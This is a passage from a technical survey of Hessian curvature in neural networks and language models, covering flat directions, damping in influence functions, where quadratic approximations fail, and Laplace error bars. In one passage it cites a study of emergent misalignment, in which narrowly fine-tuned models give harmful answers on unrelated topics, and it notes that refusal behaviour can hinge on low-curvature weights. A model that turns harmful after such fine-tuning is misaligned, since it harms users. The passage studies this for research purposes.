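The first Hessian spectra came from networks small enough for an exact calculation. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, trained networks with 18 to 434 weights to separate two clusters of points. Two eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, which were close to zero. Adding weights only produced more eigenvalues near zero, while making the clusters overlap raised the two large ones. The large eigenvalues thus seemed to depend on the data, and the number of small ones on the size of the network.

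In 2017, Sagun and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 2 to 50 and found about as many large eigenvalues as classes. They explained the many eigenvalues near zero by counting training examples. For a network with one output, each example contributes one outer product to the Gauss-Newton matrix, so N examples produce at most N non-zero eigenvalues. With M weights, the matrix has M eigenvalues, so at least M − N are zero. The two-weight network has one example, so its matrix has at least one zero eigenvalue.

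That count does not guarantee any zero eigenvalues in a modern language model, which usually trains on more tokens (words or pieces of words) than it has weights. Meterez and colleagues' model had 168 million weights, including those that read and write tokens, and trained on 3 billion tokens. In models trained with small and medium batches, they still found a group of large eigenvalues roughly as big as the number of classes, which here are the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary. These eigenvalues came mostly from the layer that chooses the next token. Below this group, the curvature fell off smoothly. In the Gauss-Newton matrix, the eigenvalue ranked ten-millionth was about one ninth the size of the one ranked millionth. No gap separated curved directions from flat ones, so anyone who calls a direction flat in such a model has to choose a threshold.

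Small eigenvalues also matter because there are so many of them. Ghorbani and colleagues found that more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues in their image classifiers were close to zero. But in one network without normalisation layers, these eigenvalues made up almost half of the sum of all absolute eigenvalues. If the weights move by the same amount in every direction, the flat directions together can therefore contribute about as much to the predicted change in loss as the few sharp ones.

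Sagun and colleagues had also found negative eigenvalues after training, but they were much smaller in magnitude than the large positive ones. Ghorbani and colleagues found no such imbalance in a larger experiment with an ImageNet classifier, where the negative eigenvalues had a total magnitude of 0.434 and the positive ones 0.449, on a common scale. They suggested that the earlier result came from small datasets, which a network can fit almost perfectly. When the fit is nearly perfect, the Hessian is close to the Gauss-Newton matrix, which cannot have negative eigenvalues.

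### A model with 120 billion weights

In February 2026, Granziol and Juarev published the first estimated spectrum for a language model with more than 100 billion weights, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion. Some eigenvalues were extremely large and negative, so the loss curves steeply downward in some directions. Granziol and Juarev concluded that the model had not memorised the text they used, and suggested a link to hallucination, in which language models fluently state false things.

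The run had only 10 Lanczos steps, so 10 numbers represent about 120 billion eigenvalues, too few to show anything about the flat part of the spectrum. Granziol and Juarev also skipped the repeated subtraction that keeps the directions perpendicular, for lack of memory. The large negative eigenvalues are more dependable, since Lanczos finds extremes first and, without rounding errors, never returns a value below the lowest true eigenvalue.

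The choice of text limits the conclusion more. They computed the loss on 64-token passages from WikiText-2, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. They did not know what data OpenAI had trained on or how it had trained, and they call the plot only indicative. The trained weights could be close to a stationary point of the training loss but far from one of the WikiText-2 loss, so the negative eigenvalues do not show that training stopped short of a minimum. Meterez and colleagues provide better evidence of that, because they measured curvature on the same kind of text they had trained on and still found negative eigenvalues. After they rescaled the Hessian by the Adam optimiser's step sizes, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a medium batch size and much larger at a large batch size.

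### Curvature between layers

K-FAC and EK-FAC ignore curvature between layers, which is known as the block-diagonal assumption. Recent tools still rely on this assumption, including the one in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), which traces behaviour to groups of training examples.

Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption with random vectors. They computed Hv for a random v and took the part of the result that belongs to one layer. They then set every entry of v outside that layer to zero, multiplied this new vector by H and compared the same part. If there were no curvature between layers, the two results would be identical, so the relative error would be 0 and the cosine similarity, which measures agreement in direction, would be 1.

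For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the average relative error over its 28 layers was 0.94 and the cosine similarity was 0.31. For a DeepSeek code model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on programming problems for the study, the error was 1.21 and the similarity about 0.004. Only the last layer agreed much better. The paper describes this as a catastrophic failure of the approximation.

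The Qwen result is consistent with strong coupling between layers. For a random v, the contributions of different layers are perpendicular on average, so the squared error and squared similarity should add up to about 1. Here they add up to 0.98. The other 27 layers together contribute nearly eight times as much squared length as the layer itself, but each contributes an average of only about 0.3 times as much.

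The code model's numbers are harder to explain by coupling alone, since their squares add up to about 1.47. Random noise in the two products, such as from rounding or different batches of text, would produce an error above 1 and a similarity near zero, so this result may partly reflect measurement error.

Even an accurate result on random vectors does not show that the tools fail, because the tools do not use random vectors. An influence function multiplies the *inverse* of a damped matrix by the gradient of a training example. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, dropping the curvature between layers replaces H with the identity matrix. Multiplying H by the flat direction (1, −1) gives zero, but multiplying the identity by it does not, so the relative error is infinite. But every training gradient in this network points along (1, 1). For that vector, the approximate inverse gives (1,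 1) instead of (½, ½), which doubles every influence score and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Granziol and Juarev also tested the full Hessian, whereas most tools start from the Gauss-Newton matrix. Hong and colleagues point out that in ReLU networks the two matrices have identical blocks within each layer, so the term that Gauss-Newton drops lies entirely between layers. The random-vector test may therefore include this term in the error it measures for the block-diagonal assumption, even though tools built on Gauss-Newton already omit it.

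Tests of actual tools give mixed results. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 150 million weights using steps based on the Gauss-Newton matrix. Training reached a target loss in 54 steps with the full matrix and 78 when curvature between layers was ignored, while SOAP, a strong existing optimiser, took 292. Ignoring curvature between layers therefore kept most of the benefit. However, training can tolerate some error in the approximation, because Abreu and colleagues searched for a suitable length at each step and each new step could correct the errors of the last. An influence score comes from a single calculation, so its errors are not corrected later.

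Ignoring curvature between layers did more harm to influence scores. Hong and colleagues measured matrix error on training gradients instead of random vectors. In their eight-layer network after 1,000 passes through the data, ignoring this curvature caused about 8 per cent of the total matrix error but 47 per cent of the lost accuracy. After 100 passes, it caused about 9 per cent of the lost accuracy in a one-layer network and 26 per cent in an eight-layer one. The networks were tiny, but the increase with depth is a reason for caution with large language models.

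Other research supports the assumption. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) finds that having many output classes is a major cause of nearly block-diagonal Hessians, and *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that training pushes the matrix towards this form. The blocks in these papers are smaller, with one for each output neuron of a layer. These findings are compatible with Granziol and Juarev's because many small entries outside the blocks can add up to a large error. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 equally sized blocks in each row, and the entries outside the diagonal blocks are a tenth as large as those inside. A picture of the matrix would look block-diagonal, but the random-vector test would give a relative error of about 0.95.

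### Four kinds of flat direction

A zero or tiny eigenvalue means that a small step along its eigenvector barely changes the training loss. It doesn't show whether the step changes the network's behaviour on new inputs, because a direction can be flat for at least four reasons.

Some flat directions come from exact symmetries. In the two-weight network, movement along the curve ab = 1 cannot change behaviour on any input. A straight step can, because it leaves the curve. Going from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) lowers the output at x = 1 from 1 to 0.75. Movement along the curve also changes the curvature across it, so two networks that behave identically may respond differently to further training. (Swapping two hidden units together with their connections is an exact symmetry too, but it is a jump between distant points and creates no flat direction.)

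Other directions are flat because they affect the output only on kinds of input missing from the training data. For example, if a network computes f(x) = ux₁ + vx₂ and x₂ is 0 in every training example, the loss does not depend on v, so v has zero curvature. But changing v from 0 to 5 changes the output by 5 on any new input with x₂ = 1. The changed network could pass every test drawn from the same source as the training data and still behave differently when x₂ is not 0.

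*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports evidence of this in an image classifier. It examines how the final weights depend on the initial ones and identifies a large set of directions, the bulk, in which training left the weights almost unchanged. Changing the final weights along the bulk affected predictions on random noise and colour-inverted images much more than predictions on ordinary test images.

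In a third group, the loss rises only through terms of higher order than the quadratic. Suppose the two-weight network is trained to output 0 instead of 1 and ends at a = b = 0. Its loss is ½a²b², and every entry of the Hessian is zero. If both weights move by t, the output at x = 1 becomes t² and the loss becomes ½t⁴. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.00005, and a step of 1 raises it by 0.5. Behaviour changes on both old and new inputs, slowly at first and then quickly. The learning coefficient, which measures how the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the allowed loss shrinks, takes these higher-order terms into account.

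Finally, many directions have low but nonzero curvature. In the example with x₁ and x₂, suppose x₂ is 1 in one training example out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest. With squared-error loss, the curvature along v is then 0.001. At a minimum of the loss, changing v by 1 raises the average loss by only 0.0005, but it changes the output by 1 on every input that has the rare feature. A model's refusal of a rare kind of dangerous request could depend on weights like this, and losing it would barely change the average loss. Memorised training examples can also depend on low-curvature directions, which matters for pruning.

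The spectrum alone cannot distinguish the different kinds of flat directions, because Lanczos resolves the smallest eigenvalues poorly and finite differences add further errors. Researchers can often derive exact symmetries from the network's architecture. For the remaining directions, they have to move the weights a finite distance and compare outputs on training inputs, ordinary test inputs and unusual inputs.

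The choice of inputs also affects which directions look flat. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* measures loss as the squared difference between the network's outputs and its original outputs on a chosen set of inputs. This difference is zero at the starting point, so the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian are equal there. If the set includes safety prompts, a direction that changes the outputs on those prompts in proportion to the step size will no longer look flat.

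### How damping treats flat directions

Most tools need the inverse of the curvature matrix, so the smallest eigenvalues have the largest effect. Damping of 0.01 raises an eigenvalue of 0 to 0.01, whose inverse is 100. The same damping applies to all four kinds of flat direction, although only some of them affect behaviour on new inputs. The table compares two damping values with the pseudo-inverse that Hong and colleagues used, which discards eigenvalues of size 0.0001 or less.

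| Curvature | Inverse with damping 0.01 | Inverse with damping 0.001 | Pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A Laplace approximation can use the damped inverse as its covariance. In the example where x₂ was always 0 in training, this gives an input with x₂ = 1 an extra standard deviation of 10 with damping 0.01 and about 32 with damping 0.001. The pseudo-inverse adds no uncertainty, even though the training data contain no information about this input.

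A small gradient component along flat directions can change an influence score. Suppose an example's gradient has length 1, with 99 per cent of its squared length along directions of curvature 1 and 1 per cent along directions of zero curvature. With damping 0.01, the example's influence on itself is about 2, up to a constant factor, and half of that comes from the flat directions. With damping 0.001 it is about 11, and with the pseudo-inverse it is 0.99.

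Negative eigenvalues make the damping constant harder to choose. With damping of 0.01, an eigenvalue of −0.009 becomes 0.001 and its inverse is 1,000, while an eigenvalue of −0.011 becomes −0.001 and its inverse is −1,000. A slight measurement error could therefore reverse the sign of the answer. Damping the true Hessian safely requires a constant well above the size of its most negative eigenvalue, and for a large language model, a constant that large could also outweigh most of the positive curvature. This is a practical reason to use the Gauss-Newton matrix instead.

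The resolution of the measurement sets another lower limit on the curvatures it can distinguish. If the largest eigenvalue is 100, a run of 10 Lanczos steps resolves curvatures down to about 1, so it can't show whether damping of 0.01 is small or large compared with the curvature of most directions. The same damping can also be small relative to the curvature in one layer and large in another, because the curvature before a normalisation layer depends on the scale of the weights. If those weights grow tenfold, a curvature of 0.1 falls to 0.001, which takes it from ten times the damping to a tenth of it.

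Hong and colleagues did not vary their cut-off or compare it with damping, so their experiments do not show which choice makes influence scores more accurate. Users without retraining experiments to check against can fix the damping before they see the results, then repeat the calculation with values ten times larger and ten times smaller. If the ranking of training examples or the width of an error bar changes substantially, the result depends on flat directions, and much of it comes from the damping constant.

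## Testing how far from the trained weights the approximation holds

The Hessian describes the loss near the trained weights, but pruning or fine-tuning can move the weights far enough for higher-order terms to matter. The Hessian at one point doesn't show where this happens. Testing it directly takes only one gradient, one Hessian-vector product and a few evaluations of the loss.

### Comparing predicted with actual loss

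The test should use the same step d that the tool takes. In pruning, d sets the deleted weights to zero. In fine-tuning, d is the total change in the weights, and for Laplace error bars it is a random draw from the Gaussian distribution.

1. Compute the predicted change in loss, gᵀd + ½dᵀHd. If the tool uses a stand-in for the Hessian, repeat the calculation with that matrix.
2. Add d to the weights and measure the loss on the same data.
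3. Repeat both steps for fractions of d, such as a half and a tenth, and for −d.

Measuring the loss at fractions of the step helps distinguish a step that is too long from a curvature matrix that is wrong. Halving the step should cut the change in loss, minus its linear term, to a quarter. If it does but the prediction is still wrong, the matrix is wrong. If it doesn't, higher-order terms matter at that distance. The weights need enough numerical precision to represent these small steps, because bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2 per cent of a weight.

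The table shows the test on the two-weight network f(x) = abx, starting from a = b = 1. In one direction, both weights change to 1 + t, and in the other, a changes to 1 + t and b to 1 − t.

| t | Predicted, (1+t, 1+t) | Actual | Predicted, (1+t, 1−t) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.031 |

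In the first direction, the predicted loss is 2t² and the actual loss is 2t² + 2t³ + ½t⁴. The prediction is too low when both weights rise and too high when both fall by a moderate amount, because the cubic term changes sign. In the second direction, the quadratic model predicts a constant loss while the actual loss rises, although the error is tiny for short steps.

### Why random directions say little

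Researchers often add random noise to the weights to see how sensitive a model is. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* uses this as a task-independent test. But random noise mostly measures the average curvature, which may differ from the curvature along the non-random steps that tools take.

Suppose a network has a million weights, with curvature 100 in ten directions and 0.001 in all the others. The average curvature is about 0.002, so a random step of length 1 raises the predicted loss by about 0.001. A step of the same length along one of the ten sharp directions raises it by 50. The random step moves the weights only about 0.001 along any single eigenvector, so it can stay where the quadratic model is accurate even when a tool's step of the same length does not.

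Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a Qwen language model with 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning such a model on bad advice about one subject can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf derived eight directions from the weight changes in three models fine-tuned this way and compared them with random directions. In both cases, a loss based on the model's behaviour grew as the square of the distance, with fitted exponents of 2.001 and 2.002. (The same fit correctly returned 4.00 on a planted function that grew as the fourth power.) But the total curvature was 6.9 times higher along the fine-tuning directions, so a test with only random directions would have confirmed the quadratic shape while badly underestimating the damage.

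Whether the loss rises or falls at first can depend on the direction in which the weights move. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, made two 4-bit versions of a language model with 213 million weights. They made one with GPTQ, a rounding method based on second-order approximations, and the other by training the model further with the rounding in place. The loss rose steadily along the straight line from the original weights to the GPTQ weights, but along the line to the retrained weights it fell at first and rose again only beyond them. The step to the retrained weights was much shorter than the step to the GPTQ weights and nearly perpendicular to it. This was a single run, but it shows why testing the approximation along one step can't replace testing it along another.

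### Curved valleys and non-convexity

A quadratic model treats the curved valley of perfect solutions, ab = 1, as straight, so it can greatly underestimate how much a long step raises the loss. For example, with a slope of 0.02 for the earlier penalty on the weight a and damping of 0.01, the damped formula moves the weights from (1, 1) to about (0, 2). The quadratic model predicts that this raises the original loss by about 0.00005, but the actual increase is about 0.51.

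The curve also means the loss is not convex near its minima. A function is convex if its value at the midpoint between any two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. The solutions (1, 1) and (2, ½) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (1.5, 0.75) has a loss of about 0.008. The loss at the midpoint is above zero however close together the two solutions are.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, proved that this is typical of networks with more weights than equations to satisfy. Each output on each training example counts as one equation. For a single equation F(w) = y with squared-error loss, the proof runs as follows:

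1. The Hessian of the loss is the Gauss-Newton matrix ∇F∇Fᵀ plus a second term, (F − y)∇²F, which is zero at a perfect solution.
2. If ∇F is not zero there, some points arbitrarily close to the solution have F above y and others have F below it. The second term has opposite signs at the two kinds of point.
3. Suppose ∇²F has at least three non-zero eigenvalues. At least two of them have the same sign, so on one side of the solution the second term has negative curvature in at least two independent directions.
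4. The first term adds positive curvature in only one direction, so it can't cancel both. The Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at points arbitrarily close to the solution.

For n equations, the theorem requires zero loss, a non-zero first derivative of the outputs, and an output whose second-derivative matrix has more than 2n non-zero eigenvalues. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The two-weight network fails the last condition because it has only two such eigenvalues, yet its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue of about −0.02 at a = b = 1.01.

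The theorem doesn't directly cover a language model that trains on more tokens than it has weights and never reaches zero loss. Non-convexity means that a Hessian with no negative eigenvalues at the minimum can acquire them after the weights move very slightly, and a method that requires there to be none may then fail. But non-convexity by itself doesn't ruin a prediction over a short step, because the negative curvature shrinks to zero as the weights approach the solution.

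### Growth slower and faster than quadratic

Ma and colleagues measured the shape of the loss at longer distances in three image classifiers. They trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and DenseNet121 on 50 classes of CIFAR-100, using full-batch gradient descent until the loss had nearly stopped falling. They plotted the loss along the gradient from a point on the training path. In all three networks, the loss grew more slowly than a quadratic function, which they call subquadratic growth. Over a longer range, VGG11 showed a small, sharp well inside a wide, flat one, along both the gradient and a random direction. The Hessian at the bottom of the small well contains no information about the width of the large one.

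Ma and colleagues suggest that training examples of different sizes are one cause. In their simplest example, the loss on an input x is x²w² until it reaches 1, and then stays at 1. With two inputs, 1 and 10, the quadratic approximation of the average loss at w = 0 is 50.5w². It is exact up to w = 0.1, where the larger input's loss levels off. At w = 0.5, the approximation gives 12.6, but the actual loss is 0.625. The example needs a non-convex model as well as uneven data, because the sum of quadratic losses is another quadratic.

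Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, found that the loss could rise faster than a quadratic function in six small models, including transformers trained on arithmetic and on Shakespeare. They started from low-loss points just before sudden spikes in the training loss and moved the weights along the gradient as rescaled by the Adam optimiser. The loss was quadratic close to the minimum along that line, rose more steeply further out, and then grew more slowly beyond that. Near the spikes, the quadratic region was about as wide as one typical Adam update.

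Their explanation is that confident predictions flatten the cross-entropy loss. When a model scores the correct answer much higher than the alternatives, the loss on each example is close to e^(−m), where m is the score lead. A step s along the chosen direction changes this to about e^(−m+as), where a is how quickly the lead shrinks. If a is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the total loss grows in proportion to e^(σ²s²/2), with s measured from the loss minimum. This formula gives a relative increase of 0.65 at s = 1/σ and 89 at s = 3/σ, while the quadratic approximation predicts 0.5 and 4.5. For the model trained on modular division, σ was about 230,000, so the quadratic region was a few millionths of a unit wide on the scale they used.

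These findings are compatible, since the networks, directions and distances differ, and Tang and colleagues also saw growth slow down far from the minimum. They show that the quadratic model does not always err on the safe side. Li and colleagues give an extreme case in which the loss is flat up to a distance r and then rises as ½μ(|y| − r)². With r = 1 and μ = 100, the Hessian at y = 0 predicts no change at any distance, but at y = 2 the loss has risen by 50.

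### Measurements in language models

In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rounded the roughly one billion weights of Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits. The loss rose by 0.100, but their second-order approximation predicted a rise of only 0.0008. They concluded that the rounded weights lay outside the small region where the approximation holds.

Their measurements at fractions of the step suggest that the error came from the curvature matrix instead. With the linear term subtracted, the loss rose by 0.00091 at a tenth of the step and by 0.00023 at a twentieth, about a quarter as much, as expected if the loss is quadratic. Scaling this quadratic term up to the full step and adding the linear term gives a predicted rise of 0.092, 8 per cent below the actual one. Hu and colleagues had estimated the curvature from gradients on the true labels,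 as in the empirical Fisher matrix, and their formula puts a minus sign before it, so the curvature term can never be positive. Even with the sign corrected, the term was about 1,500 times too small.

They also rounded one layer at a time. The separate increases add up to 0.093, compared with 0.100 when all the layers were rounded together. Interactions between layers therefore contributed little, at least for this step.

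*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* applies the test to a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuned on computer code. It compares the quadratic prediction ½dᵀHd, where d is the actual change in weights from each run, with the resulting rise in pretraining loss. The prediction was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small. At larger rates it was usually too high, by a growing margin, which is consistent with the loss growing more slowly than quadratically. It also became less accurate as the amount of pretraining text rose from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens.

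Meterez and colleagues measured distance by the amount of further training. At regular checkpoints of their model with 150 million weights, they replaced the loss with a quadratic function built from the Gauss-Newton matrix, trained on that for up to a tenth of the token budget, and measured the true loss at the resulting weights. Starting from the halfway point, the fall in loss stayed within 10 per cent of the fall under ordinary training for at most 1.9 per cent of the budget, and for almost none of it at two of the three batch sizes. Starting from the checkpoint at 90 per cent, it stayed that close for 8.4 to 10 per cent of the budget, or roughly 250 to 300 million tokens. These runs lowered the learning rate over time, and the agreement was very poor when the learning rate was constant.

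The approximation improved during training in Meterez and colleagues' study but got worse with longer training in the fine-tuning study. However, the two studies tested different steps. Meterez and colleagues followed ordinary training as its updates shrank, whereas the fine-tuning study switched to new data at a range of learning rates. The fine-tuning study's models had also been trained on at least 200 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 in the other study.

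Meterez and colleagues also tried a version that replaced the network with a linear approximation but kept the exact cross-entropy loss. Starting from the 70 per cent checkpoint, this extended the agreement from 1.0 to 4.5 per cent of the budget at the smallest batch size and from 4.8 to 7.7 per cent at the largest. So some of the quadratic model's error comes from approximating the loss function rather than the network.

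An approximation can predict the average loss well and still miss changes in individual answers. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) points out that a small change in weights can switch which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses while barely changing the average loss. The model then continues from different text, so its answer can diverge further with each token. For safety uses, the test should also compare outputs on the relevant prompts, especially because refusal behaviour can disappear abruptly under random changes to the weights.

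### Third derivatives and the radius of validity

A bound on third derivatives can guarantee that the approximation holds within some distance of the trained weights, without testing every step. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses an exact form of the expansion, in which the Hessian is evaluated at some unknown point between the old and new weights. The approximation's error therefore depends on how much the Hessian changes between them, and the third derivative measures how fast it changes.

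If the third derivative along a line is at most M in absolute value, the quadratic approximation's error at distance r is at most Mr³/6. In a direction of curvature λ, the quadratic term is ½λr², so the error relative to that term is at most Mr/(3λ). This relative error is at most 10 per cent if r is no more than 0.3λ/M.

In the two-weight network, both weights rise by t, which serves as the distance. The second derivative at the start is 4, and the third derivative is 12 + 12t, which is at most 13.2 up to t = 0.1. The formula guarantees accuracy to within 10 per cent up to t = 0.09, and the actual limit is just under 0.098. The guaranteed radius shrinks to zero as the curvature λ does, unless the third-derivative bound M also approaches zero, so only the bound on the absolute error is of much use in flat directions.

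Such bounds are rarely available for real networks. A network with D weights has D³ third derivatives, and measuring them at the trained weights is not enough because the bound must hold everywhere along the step. Multiplying worst-case bounds for each layer usually gives a radius too small to be useful. ReLU networks also have kinks where the third derivative doesn't exist. *VisionMX* (2026), a paper on rounding vision models, warns that a step across such kinks can invalidate the expansion.

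The exceptions involve settings very different from trained language models. Liu and colleagues use a bound on a network's second derivatives to derive a radius within which its first derivatives change little enough for gradient descent to keep making progress. In very wide networks with a linear output layer, the second derivatives shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, so a hundredfold increase in width allows a radius about ten times larger. But this result holds around random starting weights, and the proof requires smooth activation functions.

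For a single step, the predicted-against-actual test already gives an estimate of the third-order term. The estimate is half the difference between the loss at w + d and the loss at w − d, minus the linear term. In the two-weight network with t = 0.1, these losses are 0.02205 and 0.01805, which gives the correct cubic term of 0.002. This estimate applies near the trained weights and does not bound what happens further out. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) computed part of a similar correction for changes to language models' internal signals rather than their weights. For moderate changes, this partial correction correlated with how much a measured effect eroded as the changes became more aggressive, but for larger changes the correlation reversed.

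## Putting error bars on predictions with the Laplace approximation

A trained network returns one prediction per input, without showing how much that prediction would change under other weights that fit the training data about as well. The Laplace approximation estimates this spread from the loss's curvature at the trained weights. Antorán and colleagues trace its use in neural networks to David MacKay's 1992 work, when researchers usually trained with full-batch methods and stopped at a low loss.

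### From the loss to an error bar

The method treats the training loss as a statement about probability. For squared error and cross-entropy, the loss on one example is, up to constants, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A prior, which is a belief about the weights before training, adds a penalty such as ½α‖w‖², where α is the prior's precision (one divided by its variance). The error bar then follows in five steps:

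1. Add up the losses on all the training examples and the prior's penalty, and call the total E(w). Because this is a sum and not an average, its curvature grows with the number of examples.
2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the weights given the data, called the posterior, is proportional to e^(−E(w)).
3. Replace E with its quadratic approximation around the trained weights w\*. If the gradient there is zero, E(w\* + d) ≈ E(w\*) + ½dᵀAd. The matrix A is the Hessian of the summed loss, or in practice the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix, with α added to every eigenvalue.
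4. The function e^(−½dᵀAd) has the shape of a Gaussian distribution, so the approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on w\* with covariance A⁻¹.
5. For a new input, let j be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. A small change d moves the output by about jᵀd, so the variance of the output is jᵀA⁻¹j.

Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the weights have variance 1/(λ + α), so the error bar is wide when the output depends on directions that the training data barely constrain. In a classifier, the variance applies to the scores that the network turns into probabilities, and averaging over the possible scores makes the probabilities less extreme. With two classes, a score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95 per cent. If the score has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability is about 80 per cent.

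The fifth step treats the network as a linear function of its weights, so this version is called linearised Laplace. The alternative, sampled Laplace, draws many sets of weights from the Gaussian, runs the real network with each set and averages the results. Sampling can give much worse predictions, even though it avoids the linear approximation.

Suppose we train the two-weight network f(x) = abx on 100 observations at x = 1 that average 1 and have noise variance 1. The prior has precision 1 and is centred on the trained weights, a = b = 1. The summed loss has curvature 200 across the valley of solutions and 0 along it. Adding the prior's precision gives the Gaussian precisions of 201 and 1, so its standard deviation is 0.07 across the valley and 1 along it.

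A step of one standard deviation along the valley leads to a = 1.71 and b = 0.29, where the output is 0.5 instead of 1. In general, a step of u across the valley and v along it gives the output

1 + √2 u + ½u² − ½v².

On average u² is 1/201 and v² is 1, so sampled Laplace predicts a mean of about 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The right answer is 1, and 100 observations determine it to within about 0.1. The sampled mean is still 0.50 after 10,000 observations at x = 1, because more observations there leave the curvature along the valley at zero.

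Linearised Laplace keeps only the term √2 u. It predicts a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/201, or a standard deviation of about 0.10.

### Weight changes that leave the function unchanged

Sampled Laplace also underfits in real networks, meaning its predictions fit even the training data badly. Linearisation was known to help, but it was unclear why adding another approximation should improve the result. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to weight changes that leave the function the network computes unchanged.

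They split the weight space into directions where the Gauss-Newton matrix has positive curvature and directions where its curvature is exactly zero, called the kernel. The data give no information about the kernel, so the variance there is the prior's, 1/α. Moving along the kernel does not change the linearised network's outputs on the training inputs, because the Gauss-Newton matrix is built from the gradients of those outputs. It does change the real network's outputs, because the sets of weights that give the same function are curved and a straight step leaves them.

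Roy and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. A network with 44,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits, classified 93 per cent of test images correctly with linearised Laplace and 15 per cent with sampled Laplace. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 86 per cent and 10 per cent. Sampled Laplace therefore did no better there than guessing among the ten classes.

They also varied the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the number of directions with positive curvature. With the number of weights fixed, more training data raised the rank, which shrank the kernel, and sampled Laplace underfitted less. This fits their explanation, but extra data also narrows the Gaussian in the directions that already had curvature. The two-weight network separates these effects. Repeated observations at x = 1 add data without raising the rank, and the underfitting remains.

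A stronger prior reduces the underfitting, but it also shrinks the uncertainty estimates. In the two-weight network, a prior precision of 100 raises the sampled mean to 0.997 but cuts the standard deviation of a weight that the data don't constrain from 1 to 0.1. Roy and colleagues needed a large prior precision to get meaningful samples for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, and they warn that this shrinks the predicted uncertainty almost to zero.

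Their own remedy replaces the single Gaussian draw with a random walk. The walk recomputes the Gauss-Newton matrix at each small step and moves only in directions that change the function. It raised accuracy on the digits to 99 per cent without linearising the network. But it takes longer to run, and it is unclear whether it would work with the diagonal or block-diagonal matrices that large models require.

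Linearisation can also make error bars too narrow. Suppose the two-weight network is trained to output 0 and ends at a = b = 0, with the same prior precision and amount of data. The output gradient (b, a) is zero there, so linearised Laplace gives a standard deviation of exactly 0. The exact posterior's standard deviation is about 0.08, which sampled Laplace greatly overestimates at 1.

### Choosing the prior away from a minimum

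Linearised Laplace still assumes that training reached a minimum, which networks with normalisation layers and weight decay do not have. Antorán and colleagues found that the main damage comes through the prior precision α. Software often chooses α by maximising the model evidence, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. Setting the derivative of the approximate evidence to zero gives

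α = γ/‖w‖², with γ the sum of λ/(λ + α) over all directions.

The quantity γ is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. The formula assumes that w is at the minimum. Suppose γ is 10 and the trained weights have squared length 1,000. The formula then gives α = 10/1,000 = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 10 in every direction the data don't determine. If the minimum of the linearised network's loss has squared length 10, the right choice is α = 1 and the standard deviation is 1. In a demonstration with a network of 2,600 weights, using the trained weights instead of this minimum produced error bars wider than the spread of the training targets.

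The first repair still linearises the network at the trained weights, but then finds the minimum of the linearised network's loss. This loss is convex, so minimising it is much easier than training the original network. The software alternates between finding the minimum and choosing α until both stop changing. The error bar is still centred on the trained network's prediction.

A second repair deals with the arbitrary scale of the weights before a normalisation layer. Multiplying these weights by 10 changes no prediction but shrinks their gradients tenfold, so if the prior precision α stays the same, the error bar in a direction the data don't determine becomes ten times narrower. The scale depends on training settings such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, so these settings can change the reported uncertainty of identical predictions. Antorán and colleagues therefore give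 each group of normalised weights its own prior precision. When a group's weights grow tenfold, its best precision falls a hundredfold, which keeps the error bars the same.

They measured the gains by the negative log-likelihood on test data, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better. The compared methods shared the same central predictions, so any difference came from the error bars. In a digit classifier with 46,000 weights, the first repair lowered the score from 0.252 to 0.017. In a photograph classifier with 23 million weights and a K-FAC matrix, it lowered the score from 0.570 to 0.190, and a simpler form of the linearised model reached 0.112. Separate prior precisions helped little for most classifiers but lowered an image-reconstruction network's score from −1.793 to −2.240 (the score can be negative for continuous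 outputs).

The gap between the repaired and unrepaired error bars grew with more training, even in networks without normalisation layers, so training for longer was not a substitute for the repairs.

### Laplace approximations for language models

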